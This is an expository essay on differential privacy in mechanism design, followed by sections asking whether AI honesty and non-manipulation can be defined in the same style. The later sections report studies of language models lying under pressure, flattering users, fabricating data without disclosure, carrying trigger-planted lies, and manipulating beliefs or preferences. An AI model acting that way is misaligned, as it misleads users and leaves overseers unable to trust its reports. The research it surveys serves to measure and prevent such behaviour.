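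Adding noise to a price can be disastrous. If every customer would pay exactly $10 for a film, noise that turns a price of $10 into $10.20 leaves the seller with no revenue. McSherry and Talwar's solution, the exponential mechanism, instead draws at random from a list of possible outcomes and favours the good ones. The designer supplies a score q(t, o) for each outcome o given the reports t. If Δ is the sensitivity of the score, the mechanism chooses o with probability proportional to

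e^(ε · q(t, o) / (2Δ)).

Changing one report alters each score by at most Δ, so it changes each of these weights by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The mechanism divides by the sum of the weights, which also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability of any outcome therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

Suppose a seller offers the film to 1,000 people, of whom 450 value it at $12.50 and 550 at $7.50, and can charge either $5 or $10. Each price's score is the revenue it would bring in if the reports were true. One person's report can change the score by at most $10, so Δ is 10, and with ε = 0.1 the exponent is the revenue divided by 200.

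| Price | Buyers | Revenue | Exponent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1,000 | $5,000 | 25 | 92.4% |
| $10 | 450 | $4,500 | 22.5 | 7.6% |

The expected revenue is $4,962, close to the best possible $5,000. If someone who values the film at $12.50 reports $7.50, the predicted revenue at $10 falls to $4,490, and the probability of the lower price rises by about a third of a percentage point. The lower price would save her $5, so the lie gains her about 1.7 cents on average.

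Roth proves that, for any s, the chosen outcome's score falls short of the best by more than (2Δ/ε) · (ln N + s) with probability at most e^−s, where N is the number of possible outcomes. In the example, the shortfall is below about $1,060 with 99% probability. That is a weak guarantee for 1,000 customers, but the bound doesn't depend on the number of customers, so the same shortfall would be trivial for a million. With a finer list of prices, the shortfall grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of customers. Roth compares this with the best exactly truthful auction known at the time, whose shortfall grew as the square root of that number.

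### If lying gains nothing, neither does honesty

The same calculation limits what a person can lose by lying. Nissim and colleagues show that for ε below 1, switching between any two reports raises or lowers her expected utility by less than 2ε. Telling the truth is therefore only one of many nearly optimal choices, and a careless or mischievous participant has little reason to prefer it.

The small remaining incentive can favor misreporting. In the film example, reporting $7.50 always makes the lower price more likely, and both kinds of customer prefer the lower price, so everyone does best to report $7.50. Suppose all 1,000 people value the film at $12.50. If they are honest, the seller almost certainly charges $10 and earns $10,000. If each follows her own tiny incentive and reports $7.50, the seller almost certainly charges $5 and earns half as much. The bound for coalitions allows this,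 because the permitted factor for 1,000 people at ε = 0.1 is e^100.

Roth addresses this by letting part of the outcome depend directly on each person's own report. The seller chooses the price privately but sells only to people whose reported value is at least that price. The customer who reports $7.50 now misses the film whenever the price is $10, so on average she loses 16 cents by lying. This deters large lies but not every lie. Someone who values the film at $10.01 has only a cent to lose at the higher price, and still gains about 1.6 cents by reporting $7.50.

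Nissim and colleagues make honesty strictly better than lying by mixing in a second mechanism. With probability 1 − q, the seller runs the exponential mechanism. With probability q, the seller picks a price at random, independently of the reports. Anyone whose reported value exceeds that price must then buy, and nobody else may.

Measure utility in units of $10, and suppose the random price is equally likely to be $5 or $10. A person who values the film at $12.50 and reports $7.50 can't buy at $10, which costs her $2.50. A person with the opposite values who exaggerates has to pay $10 for something worth $7.50 to him, and also loses $2.50. In general, let γ be the smallest loss that a lie causes at the price that exposes it, and let p be the smallest probability of drawing such a price. Honesty is the best choice if the expected penalty covers the most a lie could gain:

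q · p · γ ≥ 2ε.

Here p is 1/2 and γ is 0.25, so q must be at least 16ε. With ε = 0.01, the seller has to use the random price 16% of the time. A smaller ε allows a smaller q, but it also makes the exponential mechanism less accurate. For n customers and N prices, the expected loss of revenue per customer is at most

2ε/(pγ) + (4/(nε)) · ln(npγN/2).

The choice of ε that Nissim and colleagues recommend gives these results for the two film prices, with the loss as a share of $10 per customer:

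| Customers | ε | Chance of a random price | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0094 | 15% | 45% |
| 1 million | 0.0012 | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 100 million | 0.00014 | 0.23% | 0.7% |

These bounds are pessimistic, partly because they count the random price as earning nothing. But exact truthfulness does seem to require a large population.

The penalty would not be enough without differential privacy. Suppose 1,000 firms each value a software licence at either $5 or $12,500, and the seller charges either $5 or $10,000, whichever would earn more based on the firms' reports. If every firm reports $5, the price is $5. If one firm instead honestly reports $12,500, the price rises to $10,000 and that firm pays $9,995 more. An occasional random price can't outweigh that loss, so firms that all value the licence at $12,500 can keep reporting $5. Differential privacy limits how much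 a firm can gain by lying, so a rare penalty is enough to deter it.

The repair also needs an objective that no single report can change much. Revenue from selling one painting doesn't qualify, because if everyone else values it at zero, one person's report determines whether the seller earns anything. The seller must also be able to force people to buy, which many would resent. Nissim and colleagues reply that taxes and auction payments already bind people in this way. Another repair, mentioned in *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012), is to add payments. Huang and Kannan showed that suitable payments make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful.

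### Joint differential privacy

A price is the same for everyone, but many mechanisms give each person her own outcome. A navigation app, for example, must send each driver to her own destination. Under ordinary differential privacy, a driver who asked for the airport would have to get nearly the same directions as if she had asked for the harbour.

Kearns and colleagues therefore proposed joint differential privacy. Let M(t)₋ᵢ be the outcomes of everyone except person i. If t and t′ differ only in person i's report, then for every set S of possible outcomes for the others,

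Pr[M(t)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ.

Her own outcome may depend on her report in any way. Everybody else could pool their outcomes and still learn little about her.

The Billboard Lemma, which *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) uses to study how to allocate aid, gives a simple way to achieve this. The mechanism publishes something differentially private, as if on a billboard, and each person's outcome depends only on the billboard and her own data. For example, the app could publish noisy traffic counts, and each phone could use them to compute a route to its owner's destination. One driver's report can affect the other drivers only through the counts.

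Joint differential privacy doesn't make a mechanism truthful on its own. A scheme that pays $100 to anyone who reports being ill satisfies joint differential privacy with ε = 0, since no report affects anyone else's payment, but it gives healthy people a reason to lie. For truthfulness, the outcome must also be one that an honest person would want to accept.

Kearns and colleagues add this condition for mediators, which collect reports and suggest an action to each person but can't enforce anything. Their example shows that a mediator can suggest an equilibrium, meaning a set of actions from which nobody gains by deviating alone, and still give someone a reason to opt out. Each of 101 people goes to the beach or the mountains. If all go to the same place, those who like it best get 10 each and the others get 5. Everyone prefers company, so all going to either place is an equilibrium. Suppose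 the mediator sends everyone to the beach if fewer than half of the participants are beach lovers, and to the mountains otherwise. This rule is perverse, but it always suggests an equilibrium. With 50 beach lovers and 51 mountain lovers, everyone goes to the beach. If one mountain lover opts out, exactly half of the remaining 100 are beach lovers, so the others go to the mountains. She can join them there and get 10 instead of 5.

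A jointly private mediator prevents this, because one person's report can't tip the suggestions that everyone else receives. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, prove that if such a mediator finds an equilibrium accurate to within η, and fails to do so with probability at most β, then nobody can gain more than

η + U · (ε + δ + β)

by lying or ignoring the advice, as long as the others are honest and follow theirs. U is the largest possible utility. When a person is honest, the suggested action is within η of her best response to what the others do. If she lies, the others' actions have almost the same distribution as before, so even her best response to them can't earn much more. With U = 1, η = 0.02, ε = 0.05, β = 0.01 and a negligible δ, the limit is 0.08. Unlike the guarantee for a private price, this one depends on the others being honest.

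The proof for people who may lie requires a Nash equilibrium, in which the mediator's suggestion to one person carries no extra information about the others. In the broader class of correlated equilibria, the suggestion can carry such information, so someone might lie to get a more informative one. Kearns and colleagues therefore treat two cases separately. If people can opt out but can't lie, because the mediator can verify their reports, a suitable mediator exists for every game in which each player affects the others only slightly. If people can lie, the result covers congestion games, such as choosing routes through traffic.

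The traffic mediator simulates drivers who take turns switching to better routes, guided by noisy counts of the cars on each road. One driver has little effect on the others' travel times, so many drivers must move before any particular driver wants to switch again. This limits how often each driver changes the counts, and therefore how much noise they need. For a fixed road network, the most anyone can gain by cheating shrinks roughly as the fourth root of the number of drivers, so halving it takes about 16 times as many. (The recommendation algorithm that Barthe and colleagues machine-checked is a similar mediator for a related class of games.)

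### People who care about privacy itself

So far, participants have cared only about the outcome. But a report can also reveal private information, which *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) notes may affect someone's access to health insurance or jobs. In the film example, suppose that publishing the price reduces each person's privacy, and that this loss is equivalent to losing at most cε of utility. A lie might avoid that loss, so the penalty for lying has to satisfy q · p · γ ≥ (2 + c)ε. If c is 2, the seller must use the random price twice as often as before. A person with little interest in the film may also prefer not to take part.

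*Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011) was an early paper on participants who count privacy loss as a cost. Kearns and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding a reasonable model of how privacy loss turns into a cost. The parameter ε doesn't settle this, because it limits how much an output can reveal, while the harm depends on what the output does reveal and who sees it. Other researchers have designed markets in which analysts pay people for the use of their data. Nissim and Xiao list the main papers on both subjects in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*.

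### Recent work

The exponential mechanism is still in wide use. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) uses it to learn rules for trade between a buyer and a seller, and *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) applies it to elections. In a two-candidate election with ε = 0.1 and the number of votes as the score, a candidate who trails by 100 votes has a 0.7% chance of winning, and one who trails by 10 has a 38% chance. Many voters would find that hard to accept, even if the mechanism protected their ballots well.

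Randomness may also harm some people more than others. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (2026) studies where to put a public facility when people's locations are private. Besides the loss of total welfare, it measures the most that any one person loses when a private mechanism replaces a non-private one. Such a loss may not show up in an average, for instance if the mechanism occasionally places the facility far from a remote village.

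The indifference objection has also shaped newer designs. *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (2025) uses joint rather than ordinary differential privacy for agents that solve a problem together over a network. Under ordinary differential privacy, the results barely depend on any one agent's information, so agents have no reason to report it truthfully. Joint differential privacy still lets an agent's report affect its own result.

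Economists knew long before differential privacy was introduced in 2006 that people with little influence have little reason to lie. Roberts and Postlewaite showed in 1976 that large markets are approximately truthful, and *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) continues this tradition. It starts from an ideal allocation for an infinitely large economy and looks for the closest feasible one in a finite economy. Such results often assume something about how preferences arise or how the market grows. Differential privacy needs no such assumption because the designer builds the limit on influence into the mechanism, which reduces accuracy.

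## Can honesty be defined this way?

A truthful auction gives bidders no reason to misreport what they want. Honesty is a different property. An AI system that answers questions is honest if it says what it believes. Honesty also differs from accuracy, which depends on whether those beliefs are true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the referee repeats a mistake by the linesmen, the call is false but honest.

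Tests of language models show the same separation between accuracy and honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, questioned 30 models about facts in two ways. They asked neutral questions several times to check for consistency and establish what a model believed. They also used a "pressure prompt" that gave the model a reason to say something false. A model was counted as lying if its answer under pressure contradicted its neutral answer. Over 1,500 examples, the lying rates of ten well-known models ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). All these models date from early 2025 or before. In a later test of the same design, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the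 share that yielded to pressure was about 83%, and larger models were again not reliably more honest.

### Three formal approaches

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) expresses the difference between truthfulness and honesty in logical terms. A system is truthful if, for every statement S, it states S only if S is true. It is honest if, for every S, it states S only if it believes S. A system that never says anything satisfies both conditions.

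"Truthful AI" (2021) recommends truthfulness as the public standard because an inspector can check it without knowing what the system believes. Since nobody knows every truth, the proposed rule forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. The paper also raises the concern that a rule requiring only honesty would reward "strategic delusion", in which a system comes to believe falsehoods that it benefits from stating.

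Deception also involves a listener. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined it for causal games, which are diagrams of what each agent observes, decides and wants. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, illustrate this with an army that is strong 90% of the time. It can defend or retreat, and an enemy who sees this choice wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits it, which for a weak army is retreating. A weak army gets 2 points if it defends, because the enemy holds off, and 1 if it retreats, because the enemy attacks. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and get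 3. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, which means it intentionally causes the enemy's decision.

This definition identifies belief by behaviour. The enemy counts as believing the army is strong because it acts as if it had seen a strong army, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. An inspector doesn't need access to anyone's thoughts, but does need to know how each agent would act after observing something else. Sahbane and colleagues could check every case in their small games, but nobody has a comparable model of a chatbot and its users.

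*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a system that knows more than its overseers. It guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could replace the diamond with a fake that looks the same on camera. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases in which people know the answer. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts the system's understanding into words. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the camera would say. The two give identical answers throughout training, but only the direct translator reports a fake that people can't detect. Telling them apart would require knowing what the network represents and how that corresponds to human concepts.

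Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem about this problem. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. Suppose the people or programs that grade the answers would make mistakes in some situation outside training. Then no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if every grade during training is correct. The theorem assumes that the method does not favour some equally capable systems over others, so it does not rule out methods that inspect the inside of the network.

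### A condition modelled on differential privacy

None of these definitions has the form of differential privacy, but one that does is easy to write down. The following condition is only an illustration. Let q be a factual question, and let c and c′ be two contexts that contain the same evidence and differ only in what the listener wants to hear. For every such pair and every set S of answers, a model M must satisfy

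Pr[M(q, c) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(q, c′) ∈ S] + δ.

An answer here means the claim rather than its wording, so the model may still break bad news gently.

Suppose a tenant who hopes to leave early and a landlord who hopes to prevent it upload the same lease and ask whether the tenant may leave. If the model says "yes" to the tenant 60% of the time and to the landlord 20% of the time, ε is at least ln 3 when δ is negligible. This difference is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. *Position*, by Itamar Pres and colleagues (2026), argues for training language models to be self-consistent and likewise treats sycophancy as a failure to give the same answer when only the user's preference changes.

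The condition is much easier to test than private training, because the auditor can question one model repeatedly instead of training thousands. When only two answers are possible, enough samples can also give an upper bound on ε for that pair of contexts. A claim about every question and every listener would still need a proof, but one design supplies it. A program could extract the question and the evidence and pass only those to the model. If both listeners' requests reduce to the same text, ε and δ are zero.

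Researchers already run tests of this kind. *SyPS* (2026) presents each situation in eight versions that differ only in social cues, such as confidence or emotional pressure. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifted between positive and negative pressure, and found a larger shift when the user sounded more committed. Asking the models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced the shift almost to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that, with reasoning mode on, a user's mistaken belief turned 56.1% of the Qwen model's uncertain answers into wrong ones that agreed with the user.

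The listener may also want a finished piece of work. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gave seven models research tasks with missing data. Some instructions forbade the models to stop or report failure, and others did not. The models made up data about equally often in both conditions, but they did so without disclosing it in 20.6% of runs with the prohibition and 3.2% of runs without it. These figures come from only a few dozen runs of each kind.

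The hard part is finding contexts that differ only in the listener's wishes. A user who says "I believe the answer is B" reveals a preference but also provides evidence, since the user may know something. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to users as one case of how models generally revise their answers in response to new information, and warns that suppressing it could make them less responsive to context in general. "I hope the answer is B" would make a cleaner test because it expresses a wish without claiming knowledge.

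### A system that always tells the same lie

Suppose a system tells everyone that the lease lets them leave early. When asked what would happen in court, it correctly predicts that the tenant would have to pay the remaining rent. Christiano and colleagues say a model most likely knows its answer is wrong when it predicts the consequences of an event while denying the event, and this case is similar. Yet the system's answer about the lease is the same for every listener, so ε and δ are both zero, the best possible score.

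The MASK test could miss this lie too. It would record the false answer as the system's belief, or record no belief if related questions exposed an inconsistency, and it counts neither result as lying.

The problem is not specific to this choice of contexts:

1. A definition in the style of differential privacy picks out pairs of inputs and limits how much the output distribution may differ between them.
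2. A system that responds to every input in the same way satisfies any such limit, with ε and δ both zero.
3. An honest system that answers a question must answer differently depending on what it believes.
4. A system that always gives the same answer is therefore dishonest whenever it believes something else, even though it satisfies the definition.

No choice of neighbouring inputs can make such a definition sufficient for honesty. Privacy does not have this problem. An algorithm that prints the same word for every dataset is useless, but it still protects everyone in the data.

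The second premise fails for definitions that use a separate reference distribution, as near access-freeness does. If the reference is honest, a system that always lies will differ from it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use such a reference in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor should have no stake in the effects of its answers, which they express partly as an invariance condition. They note that a predictor with constant answers also satisfies this condition, so they separately require the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and dataset, which excludes a system that always lies. However, nobody can compute such a posterior for all the questions people might ask, and their argument assumes that training converges to it. The posterior also represents what a system should believe given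 the data, which may differ from what it does believe.

Training experiments suggest that the argument matters in practice. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small language models to give the same answer with and without a user's suggestion. The easiest way to satisfy that objective is to ignore every suggestion. They compared four methods, which match the model's output text, its internal activations, its attention patterns, or how often it gives the suggested answer. All four made the models resist wrong suggestions, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence. On questions the models got wrong unaided, the two drops in influence differed by no more than seven percentage points.

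One of Gupta and colleagues' models came close to giving a constant answer. It chose option D on 54% of questions that contained no suggestion, which made it look resistant to any suggestion of A, B or C. After correcting for this preference, they found that the training had removed only 18% of the influence of wrong suggestions placed just after the answer options.

### Requiring answers to follow beliefs

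An obvious reply is to also require that answers change when beliefs change. Pres and colleagues have a general form for such requirements, called equivariance, in which a change to the input must produce a corresponding change in the output. They also keep an ordinary measure of accuracy in the training objective to rule out trivial solutions.

Requiring a change is not enough, because a system that always says the opposite of what it believes would satisfy it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, encountered this when they defined an index of indifference to truth as one minus the absolute correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims. A consistent liar scores as low as a consistently honest model, so they also check whether the correlation is positive or negative. The second condition therefore has to require a match. If b is the answer the system believes, then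 in every context

Pr[M(q, c) = b] ≥ 1 − η,

where η is a small allowance for error.

If a listener's wishes leave the system's belief unchanged, the rule on matching beliefs already ensures that the probability of any answer differs by at most η between the two contexts, so the privacy-style condition holds with ε = 0 and δ = η. The privacy-style condition is still useful against strategic delusion, because a system whose beliefs shift to please each listener could give answers that match its beliefs perfectly and still fail the comparison between contexts. It would also rule out a system that refuses to answer only when the truth is unwelcome, if the rule on matching beliefs allowed refusals.

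The difficulty is that an inspector must know b. One substitute is to control the evidence. Liang and colleagues had a model advise shoppers, and varied what it knew about whether the cheapest product had a feature the shopper wanted. They then trained it on human feedback to increase immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the model claimed that the product had the feature:

| What the model knew | Before training | After training |
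|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The gap between the first and last rows fell from 76 percentage points to 30. Multiple-choice questions about the same products suggested that the model was no worse at identifying the truth but had become less likely to report it. A test based only on the listener's wishes could miss this change, because every shopper might hear the same false claim. But the method works only for facts that the experimenter can supply, so it does not help with the vault, where the system has information that its overseers lack.

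Other tests infer a model's beliefs from its answers, which is error-prone. One dataset of lies assumes that a model is lying if it answers a question correctly in harmless contexts and wrongly in a harmful one. In *"Did you lie?"* (2026), a second model disputed the correct answer given for 34% of the samples labelled as lies, so some of those samples may have been honest. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that counting changed answers is also misleading, because the count mixes how strongly a user's claim shifts the odds of an answer with how confident the model was beforehand. A claim that divides the odds of an answer by three would lower its probability from 60% to 33% in one model, reversing the answer, but only from 95% to 86% in another.

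Researchers can also train models to lie in response to a known trigger, much as privacy auditors plant records. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses models fine-tuned to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a phrase such as a male first name or an evening time. Lie detectors can then be tested on known lies, though a detector that recognizes planted lies may not recognize lies that arose in ordinary training. The privacy-style condition would miss the planted lies too, because the trigger has nothing to do with what the listener wants.

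### Composition and post-processing

The privacy-style condition composes as differential privacy does, with the ε values adding up across answers. If a model answers ten questions with ε = 0.1 each, the listener's wishes can change the probability of any series of answers by a factor of at most e. This limits sycophancy over a whole conversation but doesn't guarantee that the answers are honest.

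Honesty composes only in a narrow sense. If a system believes each statement it makes, every item in a list of its statements is honest. But if it is 99% sure of each of 100 independent statements, it should be only 37% sure that all of them are true. True statements can also mislead when combined, which is called paltering. For example, an adviser might say that a fund has historically had strong returns and leave out its high risks. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that restricting an AI system to true statements made it less persuasive, but that it could still increase belief in conspiracy theories by selecting and arranging facts. Even a system made up of honest parts can be dishonest. Evans and colleagues describe a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false, and they expect networks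 of AI systems to raise the same problem.

Post-processing fails more directly. Suppose an honest system says that the tenant may leave early after paying three months' rent, and a second program shortens this to "the tenant may leave early". If the second program has no information about the listener, the summary still satisfies the privacy-style condition, but it is misleading. Discarding information can't weaken a privacy guarantee, because the guarantee limits what the output reveals, but discarding a qualification can make an honest answer false.

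Evans and colleagues suggest that listeners ask a truthful system follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. The answers could help correct the summary, but only if the listener can go back to the original system.

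## Can non-manipulation be defined this way?

An adviser can manipulate a client without lying, for instance by choosing true facts that frighten the client into buying insurance. Whether advice is manipulative depends on how it affects the listener, so a definition has to cover the listener as well as the AI system.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features in existing definitions of manipulation. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. It has intent if it behaves as though it were planning how that influence will serve some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm means the influence leaves them worse off.

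Each feature is hard to use in a definition. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, and an untrained network could manipulate someone by chance. Researchers do not agree on how to measure intent in a neural network. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that covertness is only a proxy. A guilt trip, for example, can work on someone who recognizes it.

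Harm requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues cite one definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. To apply this definition, someone has to specify what would have happened without the action, which amounts to choosing a reference distribution.

### Removing the incentive to change people

A recommender system that maximizes clicks over several weeks may get more of them by changing its users' preferences than by satisfying them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to remove that incentive without deciding which preferences are good. The paper calls preferences a "delicate" part of the environment because designers can't easily say what those preferences should be, and deliberate pressure can easily do damage.

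Imagine a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. One path runs from today's article to today's clicks, and from there to the system's reward. Another runs from today's article to the user's preferences, then to tomorrow's clicks, then to the reward. A path-specific objective cuts the arrow from the article to the preferences when it calculates the reward. If Z(a) stands for the user's preferences after action a, and ā is a default action such as showing a random article, the system maximizes

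U(a, Z(ā)) instead of U(a, Z(a)).

Suppose a cooking article gets 60 clicks today, and a similar one gets 60 tomorrow. An angry political article gets 50 today but makes readers angrier, so a similar one gets 90 tomorrow. Ordinary training favors the political articles, which get 140 clicks in total, over the cooking articles, which get 120. If readers' preferences are instead held fixed at their default values, the second political article counts for only 50 clicks, and training favors cooking by 120 to 100.

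This method removes an incentive to change people but does not prevent the change. If the political article had drawn 70 clicks on the first day, the system would have shown it anyway, and readers would still have become angrier. When Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, preferences drifted more slowly and accuracy barely fell. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method also needs a model of the user, since experiments generally can't isolate one causal path over several steps.

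Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, instead penalize the shifts themselves. Their recommender earns credit for items that users would have enjoyed with their initial preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows how much simulated users valued the recommended items, judged by three sets of preferences:

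| Preferences used to judge the items | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender produced | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

With ordinary training, the recommender changed the simulated users' tastes so much that its recommendations were worthless by their original tastes. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so the result does not show how often real recommenders manipulate users.

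### A teacher and a con artist

A definition modelled on differential privacy would limit the effect on people directly. As an illustration, let B(M) be what a person believes or chooses after dealing with an AI system M, and let B(R) be the same after a reference experience R, such as talking to a neutral source. For every person and every set S of beliefs or choices,

Pr[B(M) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[B(R) ∈ S] + δ,

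and the same with M and R exchanged. If a voter would support a proposal with probability 40% after talking to the neutral source, then at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 a chatbot could move that probability only to between 36% and 44%.

Suppose a teacher explains a proof and raises a student's chance of accepting a theorem from 10% to 90%, and a con artist with forged accounts raises an investor's chance of trusting a fund from 10% to 90%. If R is no contact, ε is ln 9, about 2.2, in both cases. The inequality depends only on the two distributions, which are the same for the teacher and the con artist, so no choice of ε and δ can allow one and forbid the other.

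Real experiments show the same problem. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites figures from nine trials in which AI dialogues correcting conspiracy beliefs, the subject of *Just the Facts* (2026), reduced those beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In the paper's own experiment, a chatbot that argued against people's views on an economic policy moved those views by 0.36 standard deviations. If manipulation were measured only by how far beliefs move, correcting a conspiracy theory would count as the more manipulative of the two.

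A different reference can separate the two cases. With full and accurate information, the student might accept the theorem 90% of the time, which gives the teacher an ε of zero. The investor might trust the fund only 5% of the time, which gives the con artist an ε of ln 18, about 2.9. Whether the definition distinguishes the teacher from the con artist therefore depends on the choice of R. Copyright researchers can build their "safe model" by leaving a book out of the training data, but nobody can obtain R by copying a person and giving the copy a different conversation.

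Even a good reference covers only what a person ends up believing. If someone forges data to convince a patient that a useful vaccine works, the patient may believe exactly what full information would have led her to believe, so ε is again zero. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call this process harm, because the method bypasses a person's reasoning whatever the result. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people. On policy questions, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs, so a comparison of outcomes would have missed the difference in method.

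### Three possible references

**No contact.** A chatbot that never replies satisfies this version perfectly. It isn't a counterexample, because it manipulates nobody, unlike the system in the previous section that always tells the same lie. The objection is that a good tutor fails this version. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues note that software for ordering mathematics exercises would be useless if it did not change what students believe. The absence of a recommender is also ambiguous, since it could mean random posts, chronological posts, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Using a person's initial beliefs as the reference is worse, because it would count ordinary learning as suspicious and clear a con artist who stops a victim from having second thoughts.

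**Neutral information.** In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023), Cen, Mądry and Shah propose a baseline feed of content that the user has agreed to see, such as posts from accounts she follows. They acknowledge that if she enjoys conspiracy theories, her baseline will contain them. A chatbot has no such natural baseline, so someone must decide what is neutral. Researchers choose different baselines even in experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares chatbots with an unrelated video and with a human advocate. Akbulut and colleagues used information cards that deliberately favoured one side. A chatbot exactly as persuasive as those cards would have an ε of zero relative to them, although both change people's minds.

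**What the person would endorse on reflection** comes closest to what people mean by fair influence, but nobody can observe it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a substitute. In these polls, a random sample of citizens read balanced materials, discuss them in small groups and question experts. For the study, 4,088 people talked to one of six AI models about policy or, in a control group, about travel. Across 65 proposals, the average changes of opinion after the policy conversations correlated with those in earlier polls, while changes in the control group did not. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations did not.

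Polls cover few topics and give averages, not the conclusion a particular person would reach. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that similar changes of opinion may come from different mechanisms. Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change does not solve the problem, because a skilled manipulator may also have changed what they approve of.

### A hundred conversations

Suppose each conversation satisfies the condition with ε = 0.1, relative to a neutral conversation that starts from the person's current beliefs. Over a hundred conversations, the ε values add up to 10, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. An action the person would otherwise have taken with probability 1 in 22,000 could become almost certain. Advanced composition, which allows a small δ, lowers the factor only to about 550.

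If the limits for each conversation simply add up, a total of 0.1 over 100 conversations allows only 0.001 for each. A conversation could then raise a 40% chance to no more than 40.04%, which leaves little room for useful advice. Once the total reached 0.1, the chatbot would have to stop talking to the person.

These bounds also require the condition to hold for every person in every state of mind. A condition that holds only on average may not compose at all, as happened with Pufferfish.

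### Comparing texts instead of people

One way to avoid modelling people is to compare the feeds they read. In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) observe that a feed's effect on a user's decisions depends only on its content. In differential privacy terms, the user's decisions are post-processing of the feed. If two feeds have nearly the same distribution, so do the decisions of anyone who reads them, including the "most gullible user".

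Audits based on this idea are weaker than a proof, because a platform passes whenever the auditor can't demonstrate a difference. Suppose each post in a 20-post feed is for or against some policy, and the baseline feed is evenly split. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test that Cen and colleagues propose would pass a feed with 15 posts on one side, and a platform could repeat that slant every day.

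In *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, Huleihel and Refael (2022) therefore follow feeds over time. They also average the feeds' influence across users, because a test based on the most gullible user would stop everyone from changing their opinions gradually. Averaging gives up the worst-case protection that makes post-processing so useful.

For chatbots, comparing texts is also far too strict. Two fair answers to the same question rarely use the same words, so their distributions can be far apart even if readers react to them the same way.

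### What persuasion experiments can measure

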